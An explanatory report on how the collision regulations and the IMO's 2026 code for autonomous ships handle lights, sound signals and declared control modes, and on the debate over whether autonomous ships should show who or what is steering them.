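# How autonomous ships show who or what is steering them: collision regulations, mode signals and declared intentions

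## How ships signal what they are and what they can do

An autonomous ship is one that software can navigate for all or part of a voyage without a person deciding each change of course. A person ashore steers a remotely operated ship over a data link. Few such ships are in service. In *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes the rules for shipping, announced its first safety code for them and said that a growing number are going through successful trials.

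Autonomous ships share the water with ferries, tankers, trawlers and yachts, whose crews avoid collisions largely by monitoring other ships' lights, whistles, radio data and, above all, movements. None of the standard signals shows a ship's control state, meaning whether a crew on board, an operator ashore or a computer program is steering it at that moment. Regulators, builders and mariners disagree about whether that should change. Some want no special signal. Others want a light, shape or sound that marks a ship as autonomous, and still others want the ship to announce by radio how it is operated and where it intends to go.

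The 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREG, covers every vessel on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. A "vessel" is any craft that people use, or could use, for transport on water; the definition does not mention a crew. States copy the rules into their own law. Ireland's *Merchant Shipping (Collision Regulations) (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order* (2012), published in the Irish Statute Book, includes the international text as a schedule.

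### Who keeps clear of whom

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", which include radar and radio, to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision. The classic test of risk, in Rule 7, is whether another ship's compass bearing stays the same as it gets closer. If it does, the two ships are heading for the same spot. Mariners in doubt must assume that the risk exists, and must not base assumptions on "scanty information".

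Rule 8 requires a ship to take avoiding action in ample time and to make any change of course or speed "readily apparent" to anyone watching from the other ship, by eye or on radar. A series of small course changes is bad practice. The manoeuvre is therefore also a signal. A computer might calculate that a three-degree turn clears the other ship by a safe margin, but the rule requires a turn that people on the other ship will notice, and one that small is hard to see from their bridge.

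Which ship should act depends first on the ships' relative positions and headings. Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead. This is the give-way vessel, and under Rule 16 it must take "early and substantial action".

Rule 17 requires the other ship, the stand-on vessel, to hold its course and speed, which lets the give-way vessel plan around it. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action. If the two get so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision, the stand-on vessel must take whatever action will best help to avoid one. The 1972 rules allowed stand-on vessels to manoeuvre somewhat earlier than before (US Coast Guard, 1973).

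The officer on the stand-on ship has to judge when it is "apparent" that the other vessel is failing to give way. If that vessel ought to turn and has not turned yet, somebody aboard may have seen the danger and chosen to wait another minute, or nobody may have seen it. The officer cannot tell which from any light or routine whistle signal, and this is probably when knowing who or what steers the other ship would be most useful.

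Geometry gives way to a second test when the two vessels are of different types. Under Rule 18 a power-driven vessel must keep out of the way of four others:

- a vessel not under command (one that something exceptional has left unable to manoeuvre properly);
- a vessel restricted in her ability to manoeuvre (one whose work has that effect);
- a vessel engaged in fishing;
- a sailing vessel.

In general, the vessel with more freedom to move gives way, though there are exceptions. Sailing vessels keep clear of vessels that are not under command, restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, or fishing. Fishing vessels keep clear of the first two so far as possible. Nearly every vessel should also avoid impeding a ship constrained by its draught, which is a power-driven ship too deep for the surrounding water to leave its course safely. One exception to the general principle is that an overtaking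 vessel keeps clear of the one ahead, whatever type each is.

All this applies to ships in sight of one another. Ships that cannot see each other in fog follow Rule 19, which has no stand-on vessel. Each must go at a speed that suits the visibility, and a ship that detects another by radar alone and finds a close-quarters situation developing must take avoiding action in good time.

### Lights, shapes and sounds

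The order of priority works only if mariners can tell from a distance what sort of vessel is approaching, which at night they do by its lights. A power-driven vessel under way shows a white masthead light facing forward, a second and higher one further aft if it is 50 metres or longer, a green sidelight to starboard, a red one to port and a white light at the stern. Each sidelight covers an arc of 112.5 degrees starting from straight ahead, the masthead light covers both those arcs, and the sternlight covers the remaining 135 degrees. So an observer who sees white masthead lights and a green sidelight is looking at the starboard side of a ship moving from left to right.

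A ship in a special situation shows coloured all-round lights in a vertical line, either in addition to some of its ordinary navigation lights or in place of them. Two red lights mean the ship is not under command, and red, white, red means it is restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. Red over white means a fishing vessel, green over white a trawler, and white over red a pilot vessel on duty. A ship constrained by its draught may show three red lights, but doesn't have to. By day, ships hoist black shapes instead. Two balls mean not under command, a ball, a diamond and a ball mean restricted in ability to manoeuvre, and a cylinder means constrained by draught. The balls must be at least 0.6 metres across, though a ship under 20 metres long may carry smaller ones.

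Under Rule 20, ships must show their lights from sunset to sunrise in all weathers, and also in daytime when visibility is poor. They must show their shapes by day. Between sunset and sunrise, they may show other lights only if those lights cannot be mistaken for the prescribed ones, do not make them harder to see and do not interfere with the look-out. Under Rule 36, ships should also avoid using strobes to attract attention. Designers of new lights for autonomous ships have to work within these limits or get the rules amended.

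How far away a light must be visible depends on the length of the ship. Rule 22 sets these minimum ranges, in nautical miles:

| Length of vessel | Masthead light | Sidelight | Sternlight | Coloured or white all-round light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m or more | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 m to under 50 m | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 m to under 20 m | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Under 12 m | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An annex turns range into brightness with a formula:

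I = 3.43 × 10⁶ × T × D² × K⁻ᴰ

Here I is the intensity in candelas and D is the range in nautical miles. T is a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁷ lux, roughly the faintest light an observer can be expected to see, and K, set at 0.8, is the share of the light that gets through each mile of clear air. A three-mile light needs about 12 candelas. A six-mile light needs about 94, nearly eight times as much, because light spreads out with distance and the air also weakens it.

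Vessels under 12 metres, including many uncrewed survey craft, need not show the signals for "not under command" or "restricted" unless they are engaged in diving operations.

Sound signals mostly concern movement. Under Rule 34, a power-driven vessel in sight of another must signal a manoeuvre as it makes it: one short blast for a turn to starboard, two for a turn to port and three for engines running astern. It may repeat the signal with flashes of a white light. A vessel that does not understand another's intentions or actions, or doubts that the other is doing enough to avoid a collision, must sound at least five short, rapid blasts. This is the closest COLREG comes to letting one vessel question another, and the signal is of little use unless a person or system on the other vessel is listening for it.

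A few signals declare an intention in advance, but COLREG limits them to tight places where two ships have to cooperate. In a narrow channel, where one ship can overtake only if the other makes room, the overtaking ship sounds two prolonged blasts, followed by one short blast to pass on the starboard side or two to pass on the port side, and waits for a set signal of agreement. American inland law goes further. Under the US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* (2024), on the Great Lakes and certain rivers, a power-driven vessel coming down a narrow channel with the current has the right of way over one coming up and must propose where and how the two will pass.

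In fog, ships can signal fewer distinctions. A power-driven vessel making way sounds one prolonged blast at least every two minutes. One prolonged blast followed by two short ones could come from a vessel that is not under command, restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, constrained by its draught, sailing, fishing or towing, and the listener cannot tell which.

Ships also identify themselves by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course, speed and status to any receiver in range. The IMO has approved a more capable alternative, the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), under rules that it expects to enter into force in January 2028.

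### A crossing at night

Suppose a container ship is heading north at 12 knots on a clear night. Off the port bow, its officer of the watch sees two white lights, the lower one to the right. The lower light is the forward one, so the other ship is moving from left to right. The other ship's bearing stays the same. It has the container ship on its starboard side, so under Rule 15 it must give way. The officer prepares to hold course and speed.

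Then a green sidelight comes into view, along with red, white and red all-round lights in a vertical line. On a ship of 50 metres or more, the masthead lights must be visible at six miles but the coloured lights at only three, so an officer relying on eyesight could easily judge the encounter by the masthead lights and have to revise that judgement at half the distance. If the other ship is surveying the seabed at 5 knots, on a course at right angles, the two are closing at 13 knots, which leaves about fourteen minutes from a distance of three miles.

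The three lights mean "restricted in ability to manoeuvre". Rule 18 now requires the container ship to give way, so it should slow down or turn to pass astern of the survey ship, early and by a margin that the survey ship's crew can see. The survey ship now holds its course and speed. The officer could infer the ship's legal status from the three lamps, and a duty from that status, although neither ship's position, heading or speed had changed.

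The officer still does not know what work the other ship is doing, because ships laying cables, surveying the seabed or transferring cargo at sea all show the same three lights. The officer also does not know who, if anyone, is on its bridge. If the survey vessel had been ten metres long, it could lawfully have left the three lights off, and the officer would have kept expecting it to give way.

### What the signals leave out

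COLREG's signals show a ship's ability to move, its activity, its means of propulsion and the manoeuvre it is making or, occasionally, proposing, but never who is steering. A yacht that starts its engine with the sails still up has to hoist a cone, point downwards, because it now counts as a power-driven vessel and loses its priority over others. A ship that switches from a human helmsman to an autopilot, a device that holds a set heading by itself, hoists no signal and shows the same lights as before.

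The collision regulations come closest to addressing who or what is steering a ship in their fog signals for towing. The last vessel of a tow must sound one prolonged and three short blasts "if manned". The condition is presumably practical, since an unmanned barge has nobody to work the whistle, and a listener could hardly infer from silence that a barge is unmanned.

The rules probably have no signal for whether people are on board because, for most of their history, people always were, and the signal would have given other mariners no information. According to the preamble to the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), the organisation's existing rules developed on the basis that a ship has at least a minimum crew on board.

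Red-white-red changes the other ship's legal duty, whereas a signal for control state would change no duty under the present rules. It would be useful only if it changed what other mariners expect, for example how soon they think the ship will turn or whether they think it will answer a radio call. Whether it would improve those expectations depends on how people behave and can't be determined from the text of COLREG.

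### Where autonomous ships fit

The IMO calls these vessels maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. Its Code defines one as a ship that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". A ship qualifies if autonomous or remotely operated technology adds to, or replaces, what the crew on board would otherwise do to run it. More automation alone is not enough. This distinction is not entirely clear, since an autopilot also does a helmsman's work.

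When the IMO first reviewed its existing rules for obstacles to such ships, in what it called a scoping exercise, it sorted them into four degrees of autonomy. CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports from seafarers, gives them in short form:

1. Some processes are automated, and there are seafarers on board.
2. The ship is under remote control, with seafarers on board.
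3. The ship is under remote control, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship is fully autonomous.

The degrees mix what is steering the ship with whether people are aboard, and another mariner might want to know these separately. The first degree would fit many ordinary merchant ships. A ship can also move between degrees, because the MASS Code allows its mode of operation to change from one phase of a voyage to the next. It could leave harbour with its crew at the helm, cross open water under software control and arrive under the control of an operator ashore. In that respect, control state is more like fishing, which can start and stop during a voyage, than like being a tanker. A trawler must not show fishing lights when it is not fishing, and a mode signal (any signal that shows others a ship's control state) would likewise have to go on and off as that state changed.

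The operator ashore works from a remote operations centre, which the Code defines as a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. One centre may serve several ships. The duties in COLREG still apply to remote operators. CHIRP points out that a remote operator must keep a proper look-out by all available means, which at present includes monitoring the VHF radio, and that uncrewed vessels should answer radio calls.

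COLREG has no category for a ship steered by software, and such a ship does not qualify for either of the two special statuses that head the list in Rule 18 just because software steers it. In the current edition, *COLREG* (2026), a vessel not under command is one that "through some exceptional circumstance is unable to manoeuvre as required by these Rules" and so cannot keep out of another vessel's way. A vessel restricted in her ability to manoeuvre is one that "from the nature of her work is restricted in her ability to manoeuvre", with the same result. Both definitions require a particular cause and a resulting inability to keep out of the way, and software control does not in itself provide either.

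An autonomous ship on an ordinary day is not a ship "not under command". The training site Knowledge of Sea gives as examples of that status a ship with inoperative steering gear, a ship whose anchor is down but not holding, and a sailing vessel without wind. An autonomous ship ordinarily has a working rudder and engines, and being steered by software is not exceptional for a ship built to be steered that way. A ship counts as "restricted" only because of its work, such as dredging, laying cable or clearing mines, and carrying containers between ports is not work of that kind.

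A program that misreads a crossing has a standing defect rather than an exceptional circumstance, even if it is arguably unable to manoeuvre as the Rules require. The remedy is to keep the ship in port. This is consistent with the MASS Code, under which an autonomous ship should comply with COLREG and has no privilege over conventional ships.

An autonomous ship is not under command if its rudder jams, or if it loses its data link and nothing on board can take over the steering. It is restricted in its ability to manoeuvre if it is surveying in a way that ties it to its course. In either case it would show the same lights as a crewed ship with the same status, subject to the exemption for small craft.

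The list of restricted vessels in Rule 3 is open-ended. In 2011 the Navigation Safety Advisory Council, a group of experts who advised the US Coast Guard on COLREG, proposed adding "a self-propelled vessel while unmanned and operating autonomously". *Seabots are coming here*, an article on whether such craft count as vessels, reported the plan in the *Journal of Navigation* a year later. The proposal suggests that the council's members did not think the existing wording covered these craft. It would have given every uncrewed autonomous vessel priority over ordinary power-driven ships and sailing yachts, and in most cases over boats engaged in fishing, simply because nobody was on board. The 2026 edition of *COLREG* has the same six examples of restricted vessels as the text that Ireland enacted in 2012, and none of them is an autonomous ship.

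## What the International Maritime Organization has decided

An American advisory council proposed in 2011 that uncrewed craft count as restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, but it could only recommend the change. COLREG changes only when the states that have joined it agree to this through the IMO. The IMO's member states took up autonomous ships in its Maritime Safety Committee (MSC) in 2017, and the committee adopted the MASS Code at its 111th session in May 2026. Under the Code, autonomous ships should follow COLREG as it stands, and there is no recommendation or requirement that they tell nearby ships who or what is steering.

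### The scoping exercise

The committee began by having volunteer member states review the existing treaties provision by provision. For each of the four degrees of autonomy, they recorded whether a provision applied to autonomous ships, whether it prevented them from operating and whether it needed clarifying or amending. They then chose a remedy: an equivalence or agreed interpretation, an amendment, a new instrument, or none of these. An equivalence is a different arrangement that a ship's flag state accepts as equal to the prescribed one.

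A working group led by Henrik Tunfors of Sweden met from 6 to 12 May 2021, during the 103rd session of the Maritime Safety Committee, to complete the scoping exercise, according to IMO's *Regulatory Scoping Exercise for the Use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021). The committee approved the outcome at that session and published it as circular MSC.1/Circ.1638.

The exercise concluded that "the COLREGS in its current form is still the reference point" and should keep as much of its present content as possible, according to the trade news site Marine Link. Marine Link's article calls this sensible, but objects that the exercise did not settle which terms need attention, what performance standards ships should meet, or which lights, shapes and sound signals should change. It also expresses doubt that COLREG permits equivalences at all.

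That doubt seems well founded. SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which governs how ships are built and equipped, has a general clause on equivalents. COLREG has only a narrow exception in Rule 1, for vessels whose special construction or purpose prevents them from fully complying with the rules on the number, position, range or arc of their lights and shapes, or on their sound-signalling equipment. The vessel's government then decides what counts as the closest possible compliance. Aircraft carriers, for example, carry their masthead lights off the centreline because their superstructure stands to one side of the deck.

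Of the remedies the exercise considered, only an amendment to COLREG could create a light or shape that means the same thing everywhere. The exception lets a ship depart from a prescribed signal, but a container ship steered by software has no need to, because it can carry every ordinary light in its ordinary place. The exception does not let a government give a new signal a meaning that other countries' mariners must learn. An agreed interpretation would not do that either, though it could settle other questions, such as whether cameras and microphones count as "sight and hearing" under the look-out rule. A ship may already show an extra light within the limits of Rule 20, but no rule would define its meaning.

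COLREG's existing wording fits the first two of the four degrees fairly well, because there are seafarers aboard who can look out of a window, hear a whistle and hoist a black ball. It fits the third and fourth less well, because sensors have to do the looking and listening, and a mechanism has to raise the shapes. In the fourth, software also has to take the precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and Rule 2 holds owners, masters and crews responsible if any of these are neglected.

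The lights themselves pose no difficulty at any degree of autonomy, since a lamp works as well on an empty ship as on a crewed one. The argument for a mode signal depends on what people on other ships need to know. A review of obstacles to autonomous ships was not well suited to finding that out, because the lack of a mode signal does not stop such a ship from sailing.

The exercise's high-priority issues were also internal to the ship and its operator. They included what "master", "crew" and "responsible person" mean when nobody is aboard, what a remote control station must be able to do, and whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer. The committee decided that it would preferably address these together in what the IMO described as a goal-based instrument suitable for all four degrees of autonomy, meaning one that sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves the means largely open.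 That choice probably explains why COLREG has figured so little in the work since then, as states put their effort into a new code and left the collision rules for later.

### Five years of drafting

The drafting took longer than the committee had planned. At its 106th session, in November 2022, it aimed for a voluntary code to take effect in 2025 and a mandatory one to enter into force on 1 January 2028, according to the International Regulations Commission's *International Maritime Organisation Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 106)* (2023). By its 110th session, in June 2025, the committee had made "significant progress", according to *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)* by DNV, a classification society that inspects and certifies ships. But it had not finished the draft, and it postponed adoption to 2026.

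An extra meeting from 29 September to 3 October 2025 dealt mainly with the human element, meaning the roles, training and workload of the people involved. The committee then completed the text at its 111th session, from 13 to 22 May 2026. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) has 46 paragraphs on autonomous ships, none of which mentions COLREG, lights for autonomous ships or any other means of identifying them.

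China submitted draft certificates for autonomous ships and their remote operations centres, and the United Kingdom proposed a different format for the attached records. Russia, Spain and the United Arab Emirates were among the states that proposed changes to make the draft text clearer and more consistent. The Cook Islands objected that the draft text took too little account of the human element, and asked how the IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers who lose their jobs, especially those from developing countries.

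The IMO's report gives most other views without naming who held them. One state wanted the preamble to stress liability, possibly strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with more autonomy, and reiterated its right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters. Another view was that the Code should not create unintended barriers while the technology is still developing. One delegation doubted there was enough experience to treat a remote operations centre as an extension of the ship's bridge. A further view was that the text was mature and that substantial new matters should wait for the trial period after adoption.

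A mode signal would have been a substantial new matter by then, so the committee's silence is weak evidence of what states think about signals. Delegations had good reason to leave the subject for the next stage, whether they favoured a signal or opposed one and saw no need to argue. The record contains no vote against a mode signal and no reasoned rejection of one.

### Which ships the Code covers

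The IMO's Code applies to cargo ships that come under chapter I of SOLAS, but only where the flag state considers that compliance with other rules is impracticable or insufficient. Broadly, chapter I cargo ships are those on international voyages with a gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) of 500 or more, about the size of a small coaster. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, as well as warships, naval auxiliaries and other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service.

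The Code also excludes passenger ships, so it would not cover an autonomous ferry. For ships below 500 gross tonnage, the resolution that adopted the Code invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable". Many uncrewed craft now at sea are small survey boats or belong to navies, and most of these do not have to follow the Code.

COLREG applies much more widely than the Code, covering warships, ferries and three-metre survey boats. If states required a mode signal only in the Code, an officer who saw no signal could conclude very little, because the approaching vessel might be an autonomous craft outside the Code.

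The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments can choose whether to use it, and nearly all its provisions use the word "should". It states that autonomous ships should comply with COLREG, which adds little in law because the ships of every state that has joined COLREG must comply anyway. This provision is in the Code's third part. A flag state may agree to waive chapters of that part when it approves a particular ship, but a waiver would not release the ship from COLREG itself.

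### What the Code provides on collisions and modes

Chapter 16 divides navigation into four tasks: planning the voyage, keeping track of the situation, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Any of these may be autonomous or remotely operated, and the mode may differ from task to task. For collision avoidance, the system should be able to comply with COLREG. Changes of course or speed should be timely, stay within safe operating limits and not create an intolerable risk to other ships. The chapter does not repeat the COLREG rule that a manoeuvre must be "readily apparent" to the other ship, but that rule still applies.

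Under chapter 8 of the Code, designers should describe a ship's operating conditions on the understanding that a MASS "does not have any privilege over conventional ships". The main effect on signals is to rule out a light that would oblige other vessels to keep clear of every autonomous ship, because that would be a privilege. The Code does not prohibit a light that only informs other vessels, which would not be a privilege.

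Under section 8.6, the ship's designers and operators should describe its modes of operation in a document called the concept of operations, which the flag state uses when it approves the ship. For each mode, the document should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether a person or software performs them, who or what supervises, and whether each of these is on board or ashore. It should also give the criteria for switching between modes.

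The record attached to the ship's safety certificate has a table showing who or what handles collision avoidance in different waters. A coaster's entry might show that an officer on board handles it in harbour, and that software on board handles it in open water while an operator ashore supervises. This is almost exactly the information a mode signal would give. However, an officer on a ship two miles away could not read the table as a port inspector could, and would also need to know which row applied at that moment.

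Several provisions require the ship or its operators to pass on information of this kind. The Code directs it as follows:

| Information | Who should receive it | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modes for each phase of the voyage | The flag state, through the concept of operations and the ship's record | 8.6, annex 2, appendix |
| A change to a fallback state | Crew on board and remote operators | 8.4.5 |
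| The place from which control is being exercised | People in the remote operations centre and on board | 18.2.5 |
| The urgency of different alerts | Crew, remote operators and "relevant third parties" | 13.2.2 |
| Logged data on the ship's operation | The flag state and accident investigators, on request | 9.10.5 |
| Security-related information | The operations centre, governments, ports and the company, on request | 12.3.2 |
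| Information to keep responders and other ships safe | Not specified; applies during and after a security event | 12.6 |

No provision in the Code or its annexes requires a MASS to tell nearby ships which mode it is operating in, that its mode has changed, or that it has entered a fallback state.

The last row of the table comes nearest to such a duty, since it mentions other ships. But it concerns attacks, intrusions and similar events, and a ship could comply by warning others to stay away without saying who was in control. The row on alerts is also close. Entering a fallback state is one of the Code's examples of an alert, and third parties should have the means to judge how urgent an alert is. The definition of third parties covers people and bodies "engaging with" the ship, such as ports, pilots and the shore stations that monitor traffic. An officer on a passing ship might count after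 calling the ship by radio, but hardly before. In any case, the provision is about ranking alerts by urgency.

Some of the general language is less useful than it sounds. Chapter 9 calls for transparency in the design of systems, and chapter 10 calls for software that is transparent and explainable to "relevant personnel" and auditors. Under chapter 6, operators should communicate any conditions that a flag state places on the ship to "relevant parties", which the Code does not define. These seem to be standing conditions, such as a limit on where the ship may sail, and would not help an officer interpret a particular encounter.

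Even the indicator in the operations centre only has to show where control is located. An indicator that showed nothing more would read "on board" both for a captain at the helm and for a program running in a cabinet behind the bridge. The ship must also log enough data to reconstruct its automated decisions, and keep the data for at least 30 days. After a collision, investigators could therefore establish whether a person or a program had been in control, which the other ship's officer could not have known beforehand.

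Under chapter 18 of the Code, remote operators should be able to monitor the radio traffic their ship receives and speak through its equipment. An officer on another ship could therefore call on VHF and ask who is steering. The Code does not oblige anyone to answer that question, and the two ships may be close by the time the officer thinks of asking.

The omission could matter most in fallback states. Suppose a cargo ship under software control loses its data link, and the approved response is to slow to four knots and hold its course. The Code requires that the ship be able to notify its remote operators and any crew aboard. A ferry is crossing from its starboard side, so the cargo ship has to give way, but the ferry's crew can see only that it has slowed down. If the cargo ship can no longer keep out of the way as COLREG requires, it is not under command and must show two red lights. If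 its software can still detect the ferry and turn, it shows the same lights as before, even though it is now outside the limits its designers set for its operation.

### The trial period and the mandatory code

The committee intends to learn from the voluntary Code, in what it calls an experience-building phase, before it makes a mandatory one. In May 2026 it asked its working group to draft a framework for the phase if time allowed, but the group did not have time. The IMO put the task on the agenda of the 112th session, due in December 2026, where a new working group is to decide how states should report and what data they should collect.

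States and industry had already submitted proposals. Korea suggested three stages, modelled on the phase the IMO ran for its convention on ships' ballast water. Japan wanted a standard feedback form and three categories of feedback. One Sea, an industry association, asked for strict deadlines to keep work on the mandatory code on schedule. Japan also reported on trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, and Russia described its experience with autonomous ships under its own flag.

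The IMO's secretariat supplied a first list of topics, document MSC 111/5/4, drawn from the committee's decisions on autonomous ships since 2017. The IMO's report on the session does not name the topics, so it is unclear whether they include signals or COLREG. The committee also involved six of its specialist sub-committees, including the one for navigation and communications, but left the questions for each of them to the December session. A request to the navigation sub-committee would be the obvious way to get mode signals on the agenda.

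The design of the reporting form may matter as much as the list. The operators of autonomous ships will know when one of them came uncomfortably close to another vessel, and can report it. The other vessel's crew often won't know that they met an autonomous ship, because it had no signal, so they will have no reason to report it. A form that only operators fill in would record the software's assessment of an encounter but not the other crew's view of it. To find out whether a mode signal would help, the states would have to seek out those crews, or equip some trial ships with a signal and compare them with ships that have none.

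Under the IMO's timetable, the committee will develop the mandatory code in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030. The code is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS, four years later than the committee planned in 2022. Several delegations in the working group called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036. The group conceded that 2032 was ambitious. It kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date.

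The four-year gaps probably reflect the IMO's normal four-year cycle for bringing SOLAS amendments into force. Under SOLAS, governments must have at least a year to object to an amendment, which enters into force six months after that period ends. Adoption on 1 July 2030 would therefore allow entry into force on 1 January 2032 at the earliest, which leaves little slack in the schedule. If the committee adopts the code a few months late, the binding rules could be delayed until 2036.

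### How states could change COLREG

The procedure for amending COLREG, set out in Article VI of the convention, is slower than the one for SOLAS. Any state that has joined COLREG can propose an amendment, which the IMO must then consider. If the Maritime Safety Committee adopts the proposal by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, the IMO sends the text to all parties and members at least six months before its Assembly, the meeting of all member states, considers it. The Assembly must also adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority.

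When the Assembly adopts an amendment to COLREG, it sets a date for entry into force and an earlier deadline for objections. The amendment takes effect unless more than one third of the parties object by the deadline. Since COLREG has about 160 parties, blocking an amendment would take more than fifty objections. States do not have to ratify the change, so it avoids the long wait that many treaties face.

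A state that objects to an amendment keeps the old text even if the amendment enters into force. This is a nuisance for most rules, but it could defeat the purpose of a signal. If a few states with large fleets opted out of a light for autonomous ships, other mariners could no longer take the absence of the light as a sign that people were in control.

The last step in amending the collision regulations, from adoption by the Assembly to entry into force, has tended to take about two years. The British shipping notice *MSN 1781 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation Safety* (2023) records a set of amendments that the Assembly adopted in December 2013 and that came into force on 1 January 2016. They added what *COLREG* lists as Part F, on verifying compliance, and did not change the rules on lights. An earlier set, adopted in November 2001, added a flashing red light for wing-in-ground craft, which fly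 just above the water, to show when taking off, landing or flying near the surface. That rule took effect in November 2003.

The Assembly normally meets every second year, most recently in late 2025. For a mode signal to come into force with the mandatory code in January 2032, the Assembly would have to adopt it in late 2029, which leaves the usual two years for objections and preparation. The committee would have to approve it by about the middle of 2029. Adoption at the late 2027 session would require committee approval in the first half of that year, when the experience-building phase will have produced hardly any results. The Assembly could set a shorter period before entry into force, but shipowners would need time to fit the lights and mariners would need time to learn them.

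Article VI does not tie an amendment to the mandatory MASS Code, so a state convinced of the need could propose one now. Rule 1 also lets governments make special rules for harbours, rivers and other inland waters connected with the high seas, provided that these conform to COLREG as closely as possible. A port could use that power to test a light on local autonomous vessels, and the trial might supply some of the evidence that the IMO lacks.

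Radio messages depend less on this procedure, because COLREG does not prescribe their content. The committee adopted rules for VDES, the new data system, at the same session as the Code. Its navigation sub-committee has since completed guidance on how ships should exchange their planned routes. According to Lloyd's Register's *NCSR 13 Summary Report*, the committee was expected to approve this guidance in December 2026.

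## The case for showing no special signal

Under the present rules, an autonomous ship shows the same lights as a crewed ship of its size and type. The best argument for leaving things this way is that an officer's duties under COLREG when meeting another ship depend on where the two ships are, how they are moving, what type each is and whether they can see each other, not on who or what is steering the other ship.

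Suppose a coaster is crossing the path of a container ship on its starboard side. The coaster must keep clear, early and by a wide margin, and a lamp showing that software was steering the container ship would not change that duty. If the positions were reversed, the coaster would be the stand-on vessel, and its duties under Rule 17 would be the same whether an officer on the container ship had fallen asleep or its software had misread the radar. A mode signal would therefore give the coaster's officer no reason to act differently.

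A special signal might even do harm. An officer who relaxes or becomes alarmed on seeing the lamp is predicting how the ship will behave from a single fact, and Rule 7 warns against assumptions based on scanty information. Programs from different makers may handle the same crossing differently. A tired officer may also handle it differently from a rested one, and ships show no signal for fatigue.

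All this assumes that the autonomous ship obeys COLREG, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019), the Norwegian researcher Thomas Porathe accepts that other mariners could learn to predict ships that always followed COLREG, whereas with crewed ships they must always allow for misunderstandings and violations. He still favours a light to mark autonomous ships, partly because software may not interpret the rules as people do.

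He gives the example of an autonomous ship whose cameras pick out a ferry through thin mist. Its software treats the two ships as being in sight of each other, so the autonomous ship, as the stand-on vessel, holds its course. The ferry's officer, who can see only a radar echo, applies Rule 19, under which both ships must act, and waits for the autonomous ship to manoeuvre, which it does not do. The regulations give every ship the same duties, but these two are following different rules. A light would not help because the officer could not see it, but a radio message might.

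People also disagree about when a duty applies. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* describes a collision between the container ship Ever Smart and a tanker, Alexandra I, that was waiting for a pilot. The tanker had moved less than a mile in about 20 minutes. Two English courts held that its course was not definite enough for the crossing rule to bind it, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2021. A programmer has to settle such questions in advance. But if judges cannot agree on them, an officer who sees a signal that only distinguishes software from people would still not know which answer the other ship was following.

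### Who supports it

Much of the support comes from people writing about related questions. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect and certify most of the world's large ships, submitted *MSC 103/5* to the IMO committee's May 2021 session. The paper cautioned against large-scale amendments made only to accommodate autonomous ships, because most of the world's fleet will be conventional for a long time and the changes could cause confusion. IACS was writing about SOLAS and recommended a dedicated chapter there. The worry about confusion also applies to lights, although adding one lamp would be a much smaller change.

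Maritime lawyers have taken a similar view of liability. The Comité Maritime International (CMI, 2025) reported that participants in one of its working groups generally thought it unclear whether autonomous ships needed different treatment after a collision. Veal and Tsimplis, in *The Integration of Unmanned Ships into the Lex Maritima*, argue that existing law can accommodate ships without crews, because the usual definitions of a ship do not expressly require seafarers on board. Neither text is about lights, but both support treating autonomous ships like any other ship.

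The industry argues that autonomous ships can already follow the collision regulations. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Ships Can Use COLREGs Effectively* reports on MAXCMAS, a Rolls-Royce project that tested collision-avoidance software on an uncrewed boat at sea and in bridge simulators. A manager at one of the partner companies said the trials had shown that an uncrewed vessel could make a judgement call even when the give-way vessel was not taking appropriate action. This is the hardest part of Rule 17, but the claim comes from a developer describing its own product.

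States' views are harder to determine because they recorded no reasons for leaving a mode signal out of the Code. *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels* (Margat and Stadermann, 2024) reports that the IMO had found in its scoping exercise that COLREG needed amending for fully autonomous ships, and had listed lights, shapes and sound signals among the issues.

New lights can be consistent with the argument from equal duties. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Give Mine Countermeasure USVs New Light and Shape* calls for a new signal for uncrewed minehunting craft, but suggests that navies could extend the change to all minehunters under 50 metres, crewed or not. Under the proposal, these craft would not manoeuvre in any special way. The light would mark their work, as COLREG's existing lights do, and would not show who was steering.

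### What a mark might lead people to do

Opponents of a mark can also point to side effects, such as the risk that mariners would take it for a claim to priority. Several of COLREG's coloured lights mark vessels that have priority over ordinary power-driven ships, so an officer might reasonably assume that an unfamiliar light does the same. Some owners would welcome this mistake, and in 2011 American advisers proposed giving uncrewed craft that kind of status.

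Priority also stops working if too many ships have it. A reader commenting in The Nautical Institute's *Displaying NUC Lights* worries that half a dozen cruise ships could drift close together off a port, with each crew considering its ship not under command. When two such ships drift towards each other, neither has a duty to give way that it can carry out. A busy strait full of autonomous ships would have a similar problem if other mariners gave them all priority.

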